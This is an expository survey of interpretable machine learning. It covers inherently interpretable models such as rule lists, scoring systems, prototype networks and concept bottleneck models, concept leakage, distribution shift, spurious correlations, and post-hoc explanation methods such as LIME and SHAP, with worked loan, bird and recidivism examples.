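# Inherently interpretable models, post-hoc explanation of black boxes, and causal representation learning

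## What counts as an interpretable model, an explanation and a distribution shift

Interpretable machine learning studies whether and how people can understand what a machine-learning model computes. A machine-learning model is a function with adjustable numbers, which a computer fits to past data so that the function can predict new cases. Researchers have taken two main approaches to making these models understandable. Some restrict a model's form while they design or train it, so that a person can read how it reaches an output. Others train the model without that restriction and explain it afterwards. A younger field, causal representation learning, tries to recover the real causes behind raw data such as pixels, and some researchers expect models built on those causes to be readable as well. Banks, courts and hospitals already use machine-learning models, often for people and in conditions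 unlike those in the training data, so it also matters how well each approach works when the data change.

### One loan refusal, two models

A bank might use a short set of rules to decide which loans to refuse. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives an example that rejects anyone with a short credit history and at least one bad past trade (a trade here is a credit account), anyone with at least four bad past trades, and anyone with a recent delinquency and a high percentage of delinquent trades. An applicant rejected under the last rule can look for the late payments in her credit file and dispute any that are mistakes. She also knows that nothing else in the file could have saved her application, since any one rule is enough to reject it. A regulator can read the whole model in a minute and see, for instance, that it does not use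 income.

The bank might instead have used a neural network, a model that passes its inputs through layers of weighted sums and simple non-linear functions, often with millions of adjustable weights. Nobody can find the reason for a decision by following that arithmetic, so the bank adds an explanation that the applicant would have got the loan with 5,000 dollars less debt and 50 per cent more savings. This is a counterfactual explanation, which states a change in the inputs that would be enough to reverse the output. Somebody with access to the network can test it by running the altered application. A successful test shows that the change would reverse the decision for this applicant, but not whether a better-paid job would have worked just as well, or whether a typing error elsewhere in the form caused the refusal.

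### Black boxes, interpretable models and explanations

The network is a black-box model. Rudin uses the term both for a function too complicated for any person to comprehend and for a function that its owner keeps secret. Outsiders know which variables go into a complicated but published model and can try to analyse its parts, but they may not even be able to submit a test case to a secret one.

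An inherently interpretable model is one whose designers have constrained its form so that people can read specified parts of its computation directly. The idea of a constraint on form is Rudin's. The constraint may make the model useful to someone, or it may force the model to obey known structure in the subject, such as a physical law or the rule that risk must never fall as debt rises. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, write this as an optimisation problem:

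$$\min_{f} \; \big[\, E(f) + C\,P(f) \,\big] \quad \text{over all models } f \text{ that satisfy the constraint}$$

Here $f$ is a candidate model and $E(f)$ is its average error on the training examples. The penalty $P(f)$ grows with whatever makes a model harder to read in its field, such as the number of rules, and $C$ sets how much error the designer will accept for a more readable model. The constraint rules out some forms of model.

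Interpretability in this sense comes in degrees. Rudin describes a range from models in which a person can see how all the variables jointly produce the output, as with the loan rules, to models with a light constraint, such as a network whose output can only rise as one chosen variable rises. A reader learns little about that network beyond this one fact. The right constraint depends on the domain. Using few variables usually helps with tables of named quantities such as age or debt, because people can keep only about seven items in mind at once. It doesn't help with photographs, because a classifier that used only a few pixels would be no easier to understand.

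A readable model is not necessarily a good one. Rudin and colleagues stress that an interpretable model lets people decide whether to trust it, and that they may well decide not to. A regulator who reads the loan rules could conclude that the bank should stop using them.

A post-hoc explanation describes a model after training and plays no part in shaping it. *Methods Overview*, a textbook chapter, likewise distinguishes interpretability by design, which depends on the choice of learning algorithm, from post-hoc methods, which start from a finished model. Lipton (2016) notes in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that post-hoc explanation is attractive because people can interpret an opaque model without giving up any of its predictive performance. According to Rudin, the most common kind of post-hoc explanation is a second model that reproduces most of the first one's behaviour. Rudin's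 objection to using these second models in high-stakes decisions is largely about their faithfulness to the original.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation correctly describes what the model computes and how its output would change if someone changed an input or an internal variable. An explanation can match the model's outputs without being faithful. Suppose the bank's network refuses people on low incomes, who in the bank's records also carry heavy debts. An explanation that blames debt will predict most refusals correctly, but it is unfaithful, and an applicant who pays off her debts because of it will be refused again.

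Writers disagree on the vocabulary. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) reserves "interpretability" for a model's structure and "explainability" for the link between that structure and scientific knowledge. Under these definitions, the standard formulas for the density of dark-matter halos are interpretable, because physicists know how each parameter affects the output, but not fully explainable, because nobody can say why the curve has its shape. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (Merry, Riddle and Warren, 2025) uses "inherently explainable" for roughly what Rudin calls interpretable.

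### Five conditions for inherent interpretability

A definition based on what a person can read leaves much to opinion. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter definition for models that generate text, which they tried to meet with their own model, Steerling-8B. They have a commercial stake in the definition because their employer, Guide Labs, sells interpretable models. The company describes itself as a product-focused research company, and its profile on the website of Y Combinator, a start-up investor, advertises access to its models for use in customers' software. The definition is still useful because an outsider with access to a model could test most of it.

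It applies to explanations that divide an output among parts of the model or its input. In the central case the parts are concepts: properties that people can name, such as "sports", each tied to a variable inside the model. A model is inherently interpretable with respect to such explanations if its training secures five conditions:

1. Nativeness: the variables in the explanation take part in the computation that produces the output.
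2. Agreement: the explanation predicts, within a stated tolerance, how the output will move when someone makes a change.
3. Validity: the change is of a kind that training covered.
4. Interpretation: the human label correctly describes what the variable encodes.
5. Coverage: the labelled variables account for at least a stated fraction of the output, and the explanation reports the remainder.

Let $\ell$ be the model's raw score for one output. Let $\Delta\ell$ be the change in that score when someone alters a variable and runs the model again, and let $\hat{\Delta}\ell$ be the change calculated from the explanation alone. Agreement requires $|\Delta\ell - \hat{\Delta}\ell| \le \xi$, where $\xi$ is the tolerance. Coverage is based on the sum $\ell = \sum_c \phi_c + \rho$, where $\phi_c$ is the contribution of concept $c$ and $\rho$ is the part of the score that no label accounts for.

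Validity is the least obvious of the conditions. A common way to measure how much a word matters is to blank it out and see how much the output changes. If the training data contained no blanks, that change may result from the model extrapolating to unfamiliar input rather than from the word's real role. Madsen and colleagues therefore train the model with blanked-out words from the start.

Interpretation can fail even when nativeness, agreement and validity all hold. In one example, a variable labeled "sports" also carries information about gender. The explanation correctly predicts the effect of turning the variable down, but a reader still gets a false idea of what the model used. Researchers call this leakage, meaning that information about the answer passes through a concept variable, or around it, without being part of the concept's stated meaning.

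Madsen and colleagues limit the guarantee to specified questions and do not claim that people can understand the whole network. The layers that compute how strongly "sports" is present in a text may be as opaque as those of any other model. The tolerance and the coverage threshold have no fixed values, so a claim to meet the five conditions means little without both numbers.

### Three hard cases

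A decision tree sorts each case through a series of yes-or-no questions until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. A large tree can be interpretable for single decisions but hardly at all as a whole. If a tree with 10,000 leaves is balanced, each path has only 13 or 14 questions, because every further question doubles the number of possible endpoints. If a bank uses this tree, an applicant can read her own refusal in a few lines, but an auditor who wants to know how the bank treats applicants in general has to read 10,000 paths. Lipton distinguishes the total size of a tree from the length of a single pass through it, and argues that a deep tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Decision trees pass Merry and colleagues' test, since exactly one path applies to any input and the combination of the parts is therefore easy to describe. But the test also requires someone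 to state what each path does in terms the audience understands, which is hard to do for 10,000 paths. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) avoids this problem by capping the depth of its standard trees.

The second case is a linear model with 10,000 inputs, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Every weight is readable, because it is the amount the output changes when that input rises by one unit. Merry and colleagues still expect the model to fail in most cases, because they also ask for a comprehensible account of how the parts combine. Saying that all 10,000 effects add up is true but tells the reader almost nothing. The model could pass if its inputs fell into meaningful groups. They work through such a grouping for PREDICT, a cardiovascular risk model used in about a third of New Zealand's primary care practices. Its 12 predictors fall into four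 clinical clusters.

Under the five conditions, however, the large linear model passes if its inputs are correctly named and changes stay within the range of the training data. Its weights take part in the computation, give the exact effect of any change and cover the entire output. The conditions don't limit how much a person has to read, which is a real gap for a model with thousands of labelled parts. Even a single weight needs careful interpretation. Lipton notes that the weight between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or weakened immunity.

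COMPAS, which American courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again, is probably a simple formula, but its owner keeps it secret. Rudin judges from the documentation that it would count as interpretable if it were public. Gambhir and colleagues hold that nobody can interpret a model they have no access to, however simple its mechanism. Both can be right, because the same formula may be interpretable to the company and a black box to the judge and the defendant. Publishing the formula would make it interpretable to them too, whereas publishing the weights of a large network would leave it mostly opaque. Rudin adds that outsiders can easily reverse-engineer a very simple formula, which gives owners a reason to make theirs complicated.

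### Two kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use. Write $x$ for the inputs and $y$ for the target, the quantity to predict. The data follow a joint distribution $p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$, where $p(x)$ describes how often each input occurs and $p(y \mid x)$ describes how the target depends on it. Either factor can change. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) gives the usual names: covariate shift when $p(x)$ becomes $q(x)$, and concept shift when $p(y \mid x)$ becomes $q(y \mid x)$. (The "concept" in concept shift has nothing to do with labelled variables such as "sports".)

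The inputs change if a bank that trained its model on middle-aged employees starts lending to students. A given debt on a given income may carry the same risk as before, but the model now receives combinations that were rare or absent in its training data. The relation changes if a recession makes applicants who look the same on paper default more often. Lipton describes a medical case in which using the model would itself change the relation. A model for predicting death from pneumonia assigned a lower risk to patients with asthma, who had died less often in the records because doctors had treated them more aggressively. If a hospital used the model to decide who needs urgent care, it would withdraw that treatment, and patients with asthma would no longer die less often.

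The two kinds of shift are easy to distinguish by definition, but sometimes data cannot show which has occurred. As *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) explains, measuring a change in the relation requires comparing $p(y \mid x)$ before and after at the same inputs. If the bank had never lent to students, its old data would not determine how students would have repaid under the old conditions, so there would be no definite answer to whether the relation had changed for them. Chen and Xia instead pair new inputs mostly with nearby old ones, using a method that moves one distribution onto the other while keeping the distances small, and then compare the targets within each pair.

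### Spurious correlations

A spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the target in the training data but is irrelevant to the relation the model is supposed to learn. *SpurBreast* (2025) constructs one on purpose from breast MRI scans. In one version of the training and validation data, all images with tumours come from Caucasian patients and all images without tumours come from Asian patients, so a network can score well by picking up ethnicity. Such a network does much worse on the test images, which come from 150 other patients among whom this link is absent. Rudin cites an accidental case, in which a network for reading x-rays picked up the word "portable" on the image, which indicated the type of machine. Testing on held-out images from the same source would not expose either fault, because those images contain the same spurious correlation.

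Networks sometimes learn a false pattern without learning the real one. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a small network on a task where the right answer depends on whether exactly one of two inputs is on, with a simpler spurious cue added to the data. The cue and the real pattern compete during training, and the cue always dominates when its correlation with the right answer is as strong as it can be.

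Some researchers define spurious features causally. *Probing the Probes* (2025) calls a feature spurious if it predicts a property without being causally necessary for it. This definition is broad enough to make fever a spurious sign of infection, although doctors are right to use it. Relying on a feature does harm when its relation to the property fails to hold where people use the model.

The size of that damage has a simple expression. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) considers a predictor $h$ that uses both core features and a spurious one, and compares it with $\bar{h}$, the same predictor averaged over the spurious feature while the core features stay fixed. On the data met in use,

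$$\mathbb{E}[(h - y)^2] = \mathbb{E}[(\bar{h} - y)^2] + \mathbb{E}[(h - \bar{h})^2]$$

The last term is the variation in the output due to the spurious feature alone. It is positive whenever the predictor relies on that feature, so removing the reliance lowers the error. The equation is exact only if, in the new data, the feature adds no information about the target beyond what the core features provide. Real features often remain partly predictive, and for those the argument applies only to the part that is no longer related to the target.

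## How interpretable models are built

Once designers have chosen a readable form, a computer searches for the most accurate model of that form. Rule lists, scoring systems and additive models suit tables in which every column already has a meaning, such as age or debt. A pixel means nothing by itself, so prototype networks and concept bottleneck models first use a neural network, the least readable part of both designs, to turn an image into features a person can look at or name.

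### Rule lists and scoring systems

A rule list is a chain of if-then statements. The reader goes down the list and stops at the first one that applies. CORELS, short for Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists, is an algorithm that learns such lists from data. Rudin prints one that it learned from records in Broward County, Florida, to predict whether a person will be arrested within two years:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
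2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

These four lines are the whole model. It predicts arrest for a 22-year-old with two prior offences, but would not if the same person were 24 or had only one prior offence. A judge could also object, for example, that the first rule covers every 19-year-old man, even one with no record, and no women. Rudin describes the model as using only age and past offences, but this version also uses sex, which Rudin's comparison with COMPAS lists as optional.

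For CORELS, the penalty in the general optimisation problem is simply the number of rules, so it picks the list that minimises

$$\frac{\text{misclassified training cases}}{n} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

where $n$ is the number of training cases and $\lambda$ is the price of a rule. If $\lambda$ is 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the training error by at least one percentage point to be worth including. Older methods add conditions one at a time and then prune the unhelpful ones. Rudin warns that they can end up with 200 conditions where five would do as well. CORELS instead finds the list with the lowest possible total. Trying every list would take far too long even on a small dataset, so the algorithm relies on theorems that rule out large groups of lists without examining them, and on data structures that avoid repeating calculations. It solved the Florida problem in under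 a minute. The list is optimal only for the training data and for the conditions that the designers allowed.

Rudin compares this list with COMPAS, a secret scoring model that takes more than 130 inputs. On the Broward County data, the two had similar true and false positive rates. Longer forms are also more likely to contain typing errors. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of entries at random, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake, compared with 3 per cent of forms with three entries. Neither COMPAS nor the rule list uses the seriousness of the current charge. Anyone who reads the list can see that, but Rudin suspects that many judges don't know it about COMPAS.

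A scoring system adds up points instead. Rudin's example comes from an algorithm called RiskSLIM and predicts arrest within three years of release. It has five lines. One gives a point to people aged 18 to 24 at release, another takes a point away from people aged 40 or over, and the other three give points for prior arrests. A printed table turns the total $s$ into a risk, and its figures follow the formula

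$$\text{risk} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s-1)}}$$

Among people with no prior arrests, a 20-year-old scores 1 point, which means a risk of 50 per cent, and a 45-year-old scores minus 1, which means a risk of 11.9 per cent. The designers limit the number of lines and require whole-number points so that people can add up the score in their heads. Rounding the weights of an ordinary linear model would be quicker, but Rudin reports that this tends to be inaccurate. The algorithm therefore searches the whole-number combinations directly, which is computationally hard.

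A reader can see all the arithmetic in either model, but not why a boundary falls at 23 rather than 24, because that depends on the training data and on the models the algorithm rejected.

### Additive models

The scoring system treats age as a curve with three steps: one point up to 24, none from 25 to 39, and minus one from 40. An additive model lets the curve for each input take any shape:

$$s = b + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_k(x_k)$$

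Here $b$ is a baseline and $f_j$ is the curve for input $x_j$. Each curve may depend on only one input. Rudin lists additivity as one kind of structure that can make a model interpretable. A bank using such a model can plot the curve for debt and read off how much any level of debt adds to the risk score. An applicant's score is the baseline plus the height of each curve at her value for that input, so she can see which inputs counted most against her.

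One common way to train an additive model is boosting. The curve for each input starts flat, and the algorithm cycles through the inputs. For each input, it fits a very small decision tree, which may use only that input, to the current model's remaining errors. It then adds a small fraction of the tree's output to that input's curve. The algorithm builds the final curves over thousands of these steps.

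The constraint prevents the model from capturing how inputs act together. If heavy debt is dangerous only for people on low incomes, no sum of separate curves can represent that. Designers can add a surface for a chosen pair of inputs and show it as a heat map, but 30 inputs form 435 pairs, too many for a person to study. Correlated inputs cause a different problem. If income and savings nearly always rise together, the data barely determine which of the two curves should include their shared effect, so two equally accurate models can show quite different curves. The curves also describe the model rather than the causes of default, just as an additive model of the pneumonia records would show asthma lowering the risk of death.

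### Prototype networks

Prototype networks classify an image by comparing its parts with examples stored during training. The original design is ProtoPNet, which has three components according to *xAI-CV* (2025), an overview of explanation methods for images: an ordinary image network, a prototype layer and a linear final layer. The image network turns the picture into a grid of vectors, one for each region. Each prototype is a vector of the same kind that stands for a patch of a training image. The prototype layer measures how similar every region is to every prototype and keeps the best match for each prototype. The final layer then computes a score for each class:

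$$a_j = \max_r \, \text{sim}(z_r, p_j), \qquad s_{\text{class}} = \sum_j w_{\text{class},j}\, a_j$$

where $z_r$ is the vector for region $r$, $p_j$ is prototype $j$ and the $w$ are the weights. The constraint is that the image can affect the answer only through these similarities. A person can read which region matched which stored patch, how strongly, and how much the match added to each class.

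Training takes several stages. The algorithm first adjusts the image network and the prototypes together, with extra penalties that pull image regions towards prototypes of their own class and away from the others. It then replaces each prototype with the nearest real training patch, which gives users a picture of it. Finally, it refits the last layer. *OPAL* (2026), which proposes a simpler method, describes this multi-stage training as a heavy optimisation burden.

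Users normally see only the strongest matches, which may not be enough to justify the answer. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) gives the example of a model that distinguishes emperor penguins from royal penguins. Two prototypes count towards each species, each with a weight of 10. In one image, the prototype for a royal penguin's beak has the highest similarity, 8, so it adds 80 points to the royal penguin's score. Someone who sees only this match knows that no other similarity is above 8, but the two emperor prototypes could still contribute as many as 160 points. The complete list of similarities would show which species scores higher, but the short explanation doesn't show how much of the score it leaves out.

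The stored patches may also fail to show what people expect. In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025), ProtoPNet mostly learned prototypes for low-level image traits instead of parts of objects. Pruning did not consistently remove background prototypes and helped less than ProtoPNet's developers had reported. A later design, PIP-Net, bases its decisions on whether certain kinds of patch are present. The same evaluation found PIP-Net's parts notably less consistent than the original study had, because the original study checked only the ten closest training images for each part. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) also found PIP-Net parts that mixed several visual concepts, and offers users a way to split them.

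A user sees two patches and a similarity score of 8, but can't tell whether the image network matched their colour, their shape or a blurred background. LucidPPN, a newer design that *OPAL* reviews, tries to separate colour from shape, though it needs another model to find the parts first.

### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model uses named concepts in place of stored patches. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues revived this older idea in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) and gave it its standard form. One map, $g$, takes the input $x$ to a list of concept values $\hat{c}$, and another, $f$, takes those values to the answer, so that $\hat{y} = f(g(x))$. The input can therefore affect the answer only through the concept values. Designers can adapt any neural network by resizing one of its layers to have one unit per concept and training each unit to match its concept. The training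 examples need labels for the concepts as well as the answer. Koh and colleagues used 36,369 knee x-rays with ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs, and 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with 112 attributes.

Training uses two losses. The concept loss $L_C$ measures how far the predicted concepts are from the true ones, and the answer loss $L_Y$ does the same for the answer. There are three ways to combine them:

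- **Independent training** fits $g$ to the true concepts and, separately, fits $f$ to predict the answer from the true concepts. In use, $f$ receives predicted concepts, which it never met in training.
- **Sequential training** fits $g$ first and then fits $f$ to the concept values that $g$ predicts.
- **Joint training** fits both maps at once by minimising $L_Y + \lambda L_C$. A small $\lambda$ lets the concept values drift away from their meanings if that improves the answer.

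Suppose a model decides whether a photograph shows a goldfinch, using three concepts and a linear final layer:

$$s = -3 + 4\,(\text{yellow belly}) + 2\,(\text{black wings}) - 3\,(\text{hooked beak})$$

The belly is in shadow, and $g$ gives the values 0.2, 0.9 and 0.1. The score is $-3 + 0.8 + 1.8 - 0.3 = -0.7$, which the logistic formula $1/(1+e^{-s})$ turns into a probability of 33 per cent. A birdwatcher sees from the contributions that the low belly value is keeping the score down, and makes a concept correction by changing that value to 1. The score becomes $-3 + 4 + 1.8 - 0.3 = 2.5$ and the probability rises to 92 per cent. The weights alone are enough to predict the effect of the correction, $4 \times 0.8 = 3.2$ points, so the explanation satisfies the agreement condition exactly. Koh and colleagues used a linear final layer for the birds but a small neural network for the x-rays,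 where nobody can read the effect of a correction off the weights.

On the x-rays, which the model graded from 0 to 3, correcting just two concepts to their true values cut the typical error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model did slightly worse than the others with no corrections and best once all ten concepts were corrected. This is expected, because its final map was trained on true values. When joint training gave the concept loss too little weight, corrections slightly increased the error. A correction can therefore break the validity condition, because it may give the final map values unlike any in its training data. The results for birds are somewhat optimistic because they assume that experts never misjudge a concept and that all birds of a species share the same attributes.

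The map from pixels to concepts stays unreadable under all three schemes. The birdwatcher can see that the model gave "yellow belly" a value of 0.2 but not how it computed that value. The network may have used the belly, the colour of the back or the branch the bird is on. A linear final layer makes only the last step transparent, and nearly all of the computation happens before it.

### Leakage

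The unreadable network matters because it can encode more information in a concept variable than the variable's name suggests. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) showed this with handwritten digits. The model had to tell odd digits from even ones using two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", on data from which every four and five had been removed. The true value of both concepts was therefore always "no". A model that used only those values would be right half the time, but this one was right 69 per cent of the time.

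The extra information came from the probabilities. A digit that looks a little like a four gets a slightly higher value than one that looks nothing like a four, so the two numbers together roughly describe the digit's shape. The final map learned to use that description. The model was trained sequentially, so $g$ had never seen the odd-or-even labels. Leakage of this kind breaks the interpretation condition, as it did with the "sports" variable that also carried information about gender.

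*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts covers. If the network encodes signs of spread in the value for tumour grade, a doctor who corrects the grade also unknowingly erases that information.

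Parisini and colleagues measure leakage for concept $i$ by comparing the predicted value $\hat{c}_i$ with the true value $c_i$:

$$\text{leakage}_i = \max\left(0,\; \frac{I(\hat{c}_i; y) - I(c_i; y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

$I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another, and $H(y)$ is the total uncertainty about the answer. The score is above zero if the predicted concept reveals more about the answer than the real concept does. A similar score compares what pairs of concepts reveal about each other. Accuracy cannot replace these measures. In one test on images of simple 3D shapes, two models predicted every concept and every answer correctly. When the researchers replaced all the predicted concepts with true values, one model matched a final map trained on true concepts, and the other scored 67 percentage points lower than that map.

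Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace the problem to the training losses, which require each variable to contain its concept but don't prevent it from containing anything else. They added a third loss that penalises any information in the variable that the concept's value can't predict. In one dataset the task was to name an object's shape from concepts that carried little information about shape. An ordinary concept bottleneck model got 99.9 per cent right, and the strictest version of their model got 24.9 per cent, so most of the ordinary model's success must have come from leakage. On the birds, where the concepts carry much more information about the answer, the same change lowered accuracy by only about four percentage points.

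Many claims of reduced leakage depend on how the researchers measured it. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that its methods consistently lowered two older leakage scores, but Parisini and colleagues had found both scores well above zero for models that should not leak at all. A low score on the newer measures can also mislead. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), which tested four designs in a single run each, an energy-based model had almost no leakage because it predicted the answer from the image rather than from its concepts. Such a model fails the nativeness condition, which is a more basic fault than leakage.

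Designers can also round each concept to yes or no before it reaches the final map. Parisini and colleagues hold that independent models of this kind cannot leak by definition. Mahinpei and colleagues disagree, because they found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together capture much about the data. Rounding removes the fine gradations that revealed whether a digit was odd or even, but the pattern of mistakes can still carry information. If a detector for fours wrongly outputs "yes" for nines, that "yes" is a clue that the digit is odd.

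### Incomplete concept sets and side channels

Leakage is tempting because lists of concepts are rarely complete. A model can't reliably recognise reptiles if nobody has labelled scales. Many designers therefore add a side channel, a set of unlabelled variables $z$ that carry information from the input straight to the final map, so that $\hat{y} = f(\hat{c}, z)$. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) reports results for bird classifiers trained on only 22 concepts. A strict bottleneck reached 48 per cent accuracy, and a model with 500 extra unlabelled variables reached 73 per cent.

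The drawback, which Koh and colleagues had already pointed out, is that the side channel may also carry information about the labelled concepts. Suppose the goldfinch model's side channel has already detected the yellow belly and added 3 points for it. When the birdwatcher corrects the concept, the score rises by another 3.2 points, so the belly counts twice. The model may then mistake another yellow-bellied species for a goldfinch. Designers also can't rely on the side channel to learn only the missing concept. Mahinpei and colleagues gave a model two of the three concepts it needed and one spare variable. The spare variable did not consistently learn the third concept and sometimes carried information about the other two.

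Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is worth having if corrections still work, and proposes adding a training loss that measures the model's error when every concept is set to its true value. With that loss, the 500-variable model responded well to corrections. On average, 4.3 of its five largest weights for each species matched those of the strict model, compared with 2.0 without the loss. This is good evidence that the model uses its concepts sensibly, but it does not show that the concepts explain most of its answers. Together, 500 smaller weights can have a large effect, and the jump from 48 to 73 per cent suggests that they often decide the outcome. The model may therefore fail the coverage condition. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) instead accepts controlled leakage about the answer if the concepts are insufficient, but never leakage between concepts.

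People seldom correct every concept, however. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) tested partial correction on bird classifiers with side channels and 50 concepts each. They corrected the concepts one by one in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's loss, the fully corrected models did slightly better on average than the uncorrected ones, but in 91 per cent of the sequences the error rose above its starting level at some point. When they added a loss that penalises any single correction that makes the answer worse, that share fell to 51 per cent and the average size of the worst setback fell by 93 per cent, with almost no change in accuracy. The remaining setbacks were tiny on average, although their proof shows that in principle the harm has no upper limit.

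### Concepts labelled by vision-language models

Incomplete lists are common partly because someone has to go through thousands of images and mark every concept in each. Newer designs use a vision-language model, a network trained on pictures together with text, to do this labelling. Some measure how well an image matches a phrase such as "yellow belly", and others prompt the model with a question about whether the concept is present. A language model can also generate the list of concepts.

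Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, compared machine-made concept labels with human ones. The quality of the machine-made labels varied widely. On the bird photographs, 97 per cent of the concepts that the best labeller marked as present were there, and it found 90 per cent of the concepts that were present. On computer-generated images of simple shapes, the labeller that Debole and colleagues judged best scored barely 30 per cent on both measures. A model could also answer well while predicting concepts poorly. In a task with photographs of celebrities, one model with machine-made labels scored 0.99 out of 1 for its answers but only 0.41 for its concepts, while a model with human labels scored 0.95 and 0.75.

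Debole and colleagues tested models that are small and old by current standards, and they expected larger ones to label better. But accurate labels would not be enough to prevent leakage. On the same photographs, the model trained on human labels still scored 0.41 on a leakage scale from 0 to 1, because its training also did nothing to keep other information out of the concept variables.

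## How a black box is explained after training

A bank that already runs a neural network would have to train something new to get a rule list or a concept bottleneck model. It can instead study the existing network, either from outside, by changing the inputs and watching the output, or from inside, by reading the numbers that pass between the layers. Each method answers one narrow question, and much of the confusion about post-hoc explanation comes from treating the result as the answer to a different question.

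### Imitating the model near one input

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, fits a simple model to a black box's behaviour in the neighbourhood of a single input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, tried it on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". To explain the output for one post, LIME

1. deletes words at random to make thousands of variants of the post,
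2. runs the classifier on every variant,
3. gives each variant a weight according to how close it is to the original, and
4. fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs, using at most $K$ words.

The fit minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2, \qquad g(z') = w_0 + \sum_j w_j z'_j, \qquad \pi(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

Here $f(z)$ is the black box's output for variant $z$, and $z'_j$ is 1 if word $j$ is still there and 0 if not. $D$ is the distance from the original post $x$, and $\sigma$ sets the width of the neighbourhood. The weights $w_j$ show which few words, by their presence or absence, best account for the classifier's output on texts much like $x$. For photographs, the procedure greys out patches of similar pixels instead of deleting words.

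For one post, the explanation included the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class. The classifier got 94 per cent of held-out posts right, so its accuracy did not reveal the problem.

LIME can only identify reasons that its simplified inputs can represent. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia photographs "retro". Greying out patches will not reveal the reason for that label, because no single patch is responsible. The linear fit may also be poor if the black box is strongly nonlinear even close to the input, though a user can measure this from the fit's errors on the variants.

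### Sharing out the credit

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members. The features are the players and the model's output is what they earn. Let $v(S)$ be the output when only the features in the set $S$ are present. With $d$ features in all, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

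$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \text{ without } i} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The bracket is the change in output from adding feature $i$ to the set $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. A Shapley value is therefore a feature's average contribution over all orderings. The values add up to the difference between the output for this input and the output with no features present.

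Suppose a bank looks at two yes-or-no features, a steady income and a guarantor. One model approves a loan only if the applicant has both (AND), while another approves it if she has at least one (OR). An absent feature has the value 0, so the baseline $(0,0)$ is an applicant with neither.

| Features present | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| income only | 0 | 1 |
| guarantor only | 0 | 1 |
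| both | 1 | 1 |

An applicant at $(1,1)$ has both features. Under AND, the first feature added contributes 0 and the second contributes 1, while under OR the first contributes 1 and the second 0. Each feature comes first in one of the two orders, so its average contribution is 0.5 in both models, and the explanations are identical. If the guarantor then withdraws, the AND model refuses the loan and the OR model still approves it. Subtracting the guarantor's 0.5 from the original score of 1 predicts a score of 0.5, but the models give 0 and 1, so under the agreement condition the explanation is off by 0.5 in both cases.

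The tie arises because the Shapley value divides the effect of every interaction evenly among the features that take part, a property that *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* (2024) states mathematically. *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition* (2023) distinguishes AND effects, which need all of their features, from OR effects, which disappear only when all of their features are masked. The even split removes this distinction. *Shapley Sets* (2023) gives the example of $x_1 + 2x_2x_3$ at the point $(1,1,1)$, where an absent feature counts as 0 on average. All three features receive a value of 1, but setting $x_2$ to 0 lowers the output by 2, while setting $x_1$ to 0 lowers it by only 1.

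Even the sign of a Shapley value can mislead about the effect of changing a feature. Lundberg and Lee asked people to assign credit for a made-up sickness score, which was 5 with fever or cough alone, 2 with both and 0 with neither. In a patient with both symptoms, fever adds 5 if it is counted first and subtracts 3 if it is counted second, so its Shapley value is the average, plus 1. Cough has the same value. Although both values are positive, curing either symptom would raise the score from 2 to 5. People's answers agreed much better with SHAP than with two rival methods, including LIME. This is decent evidence that Shapley values match how people assign credit, but it doesn't show that they predict the effect of a change.

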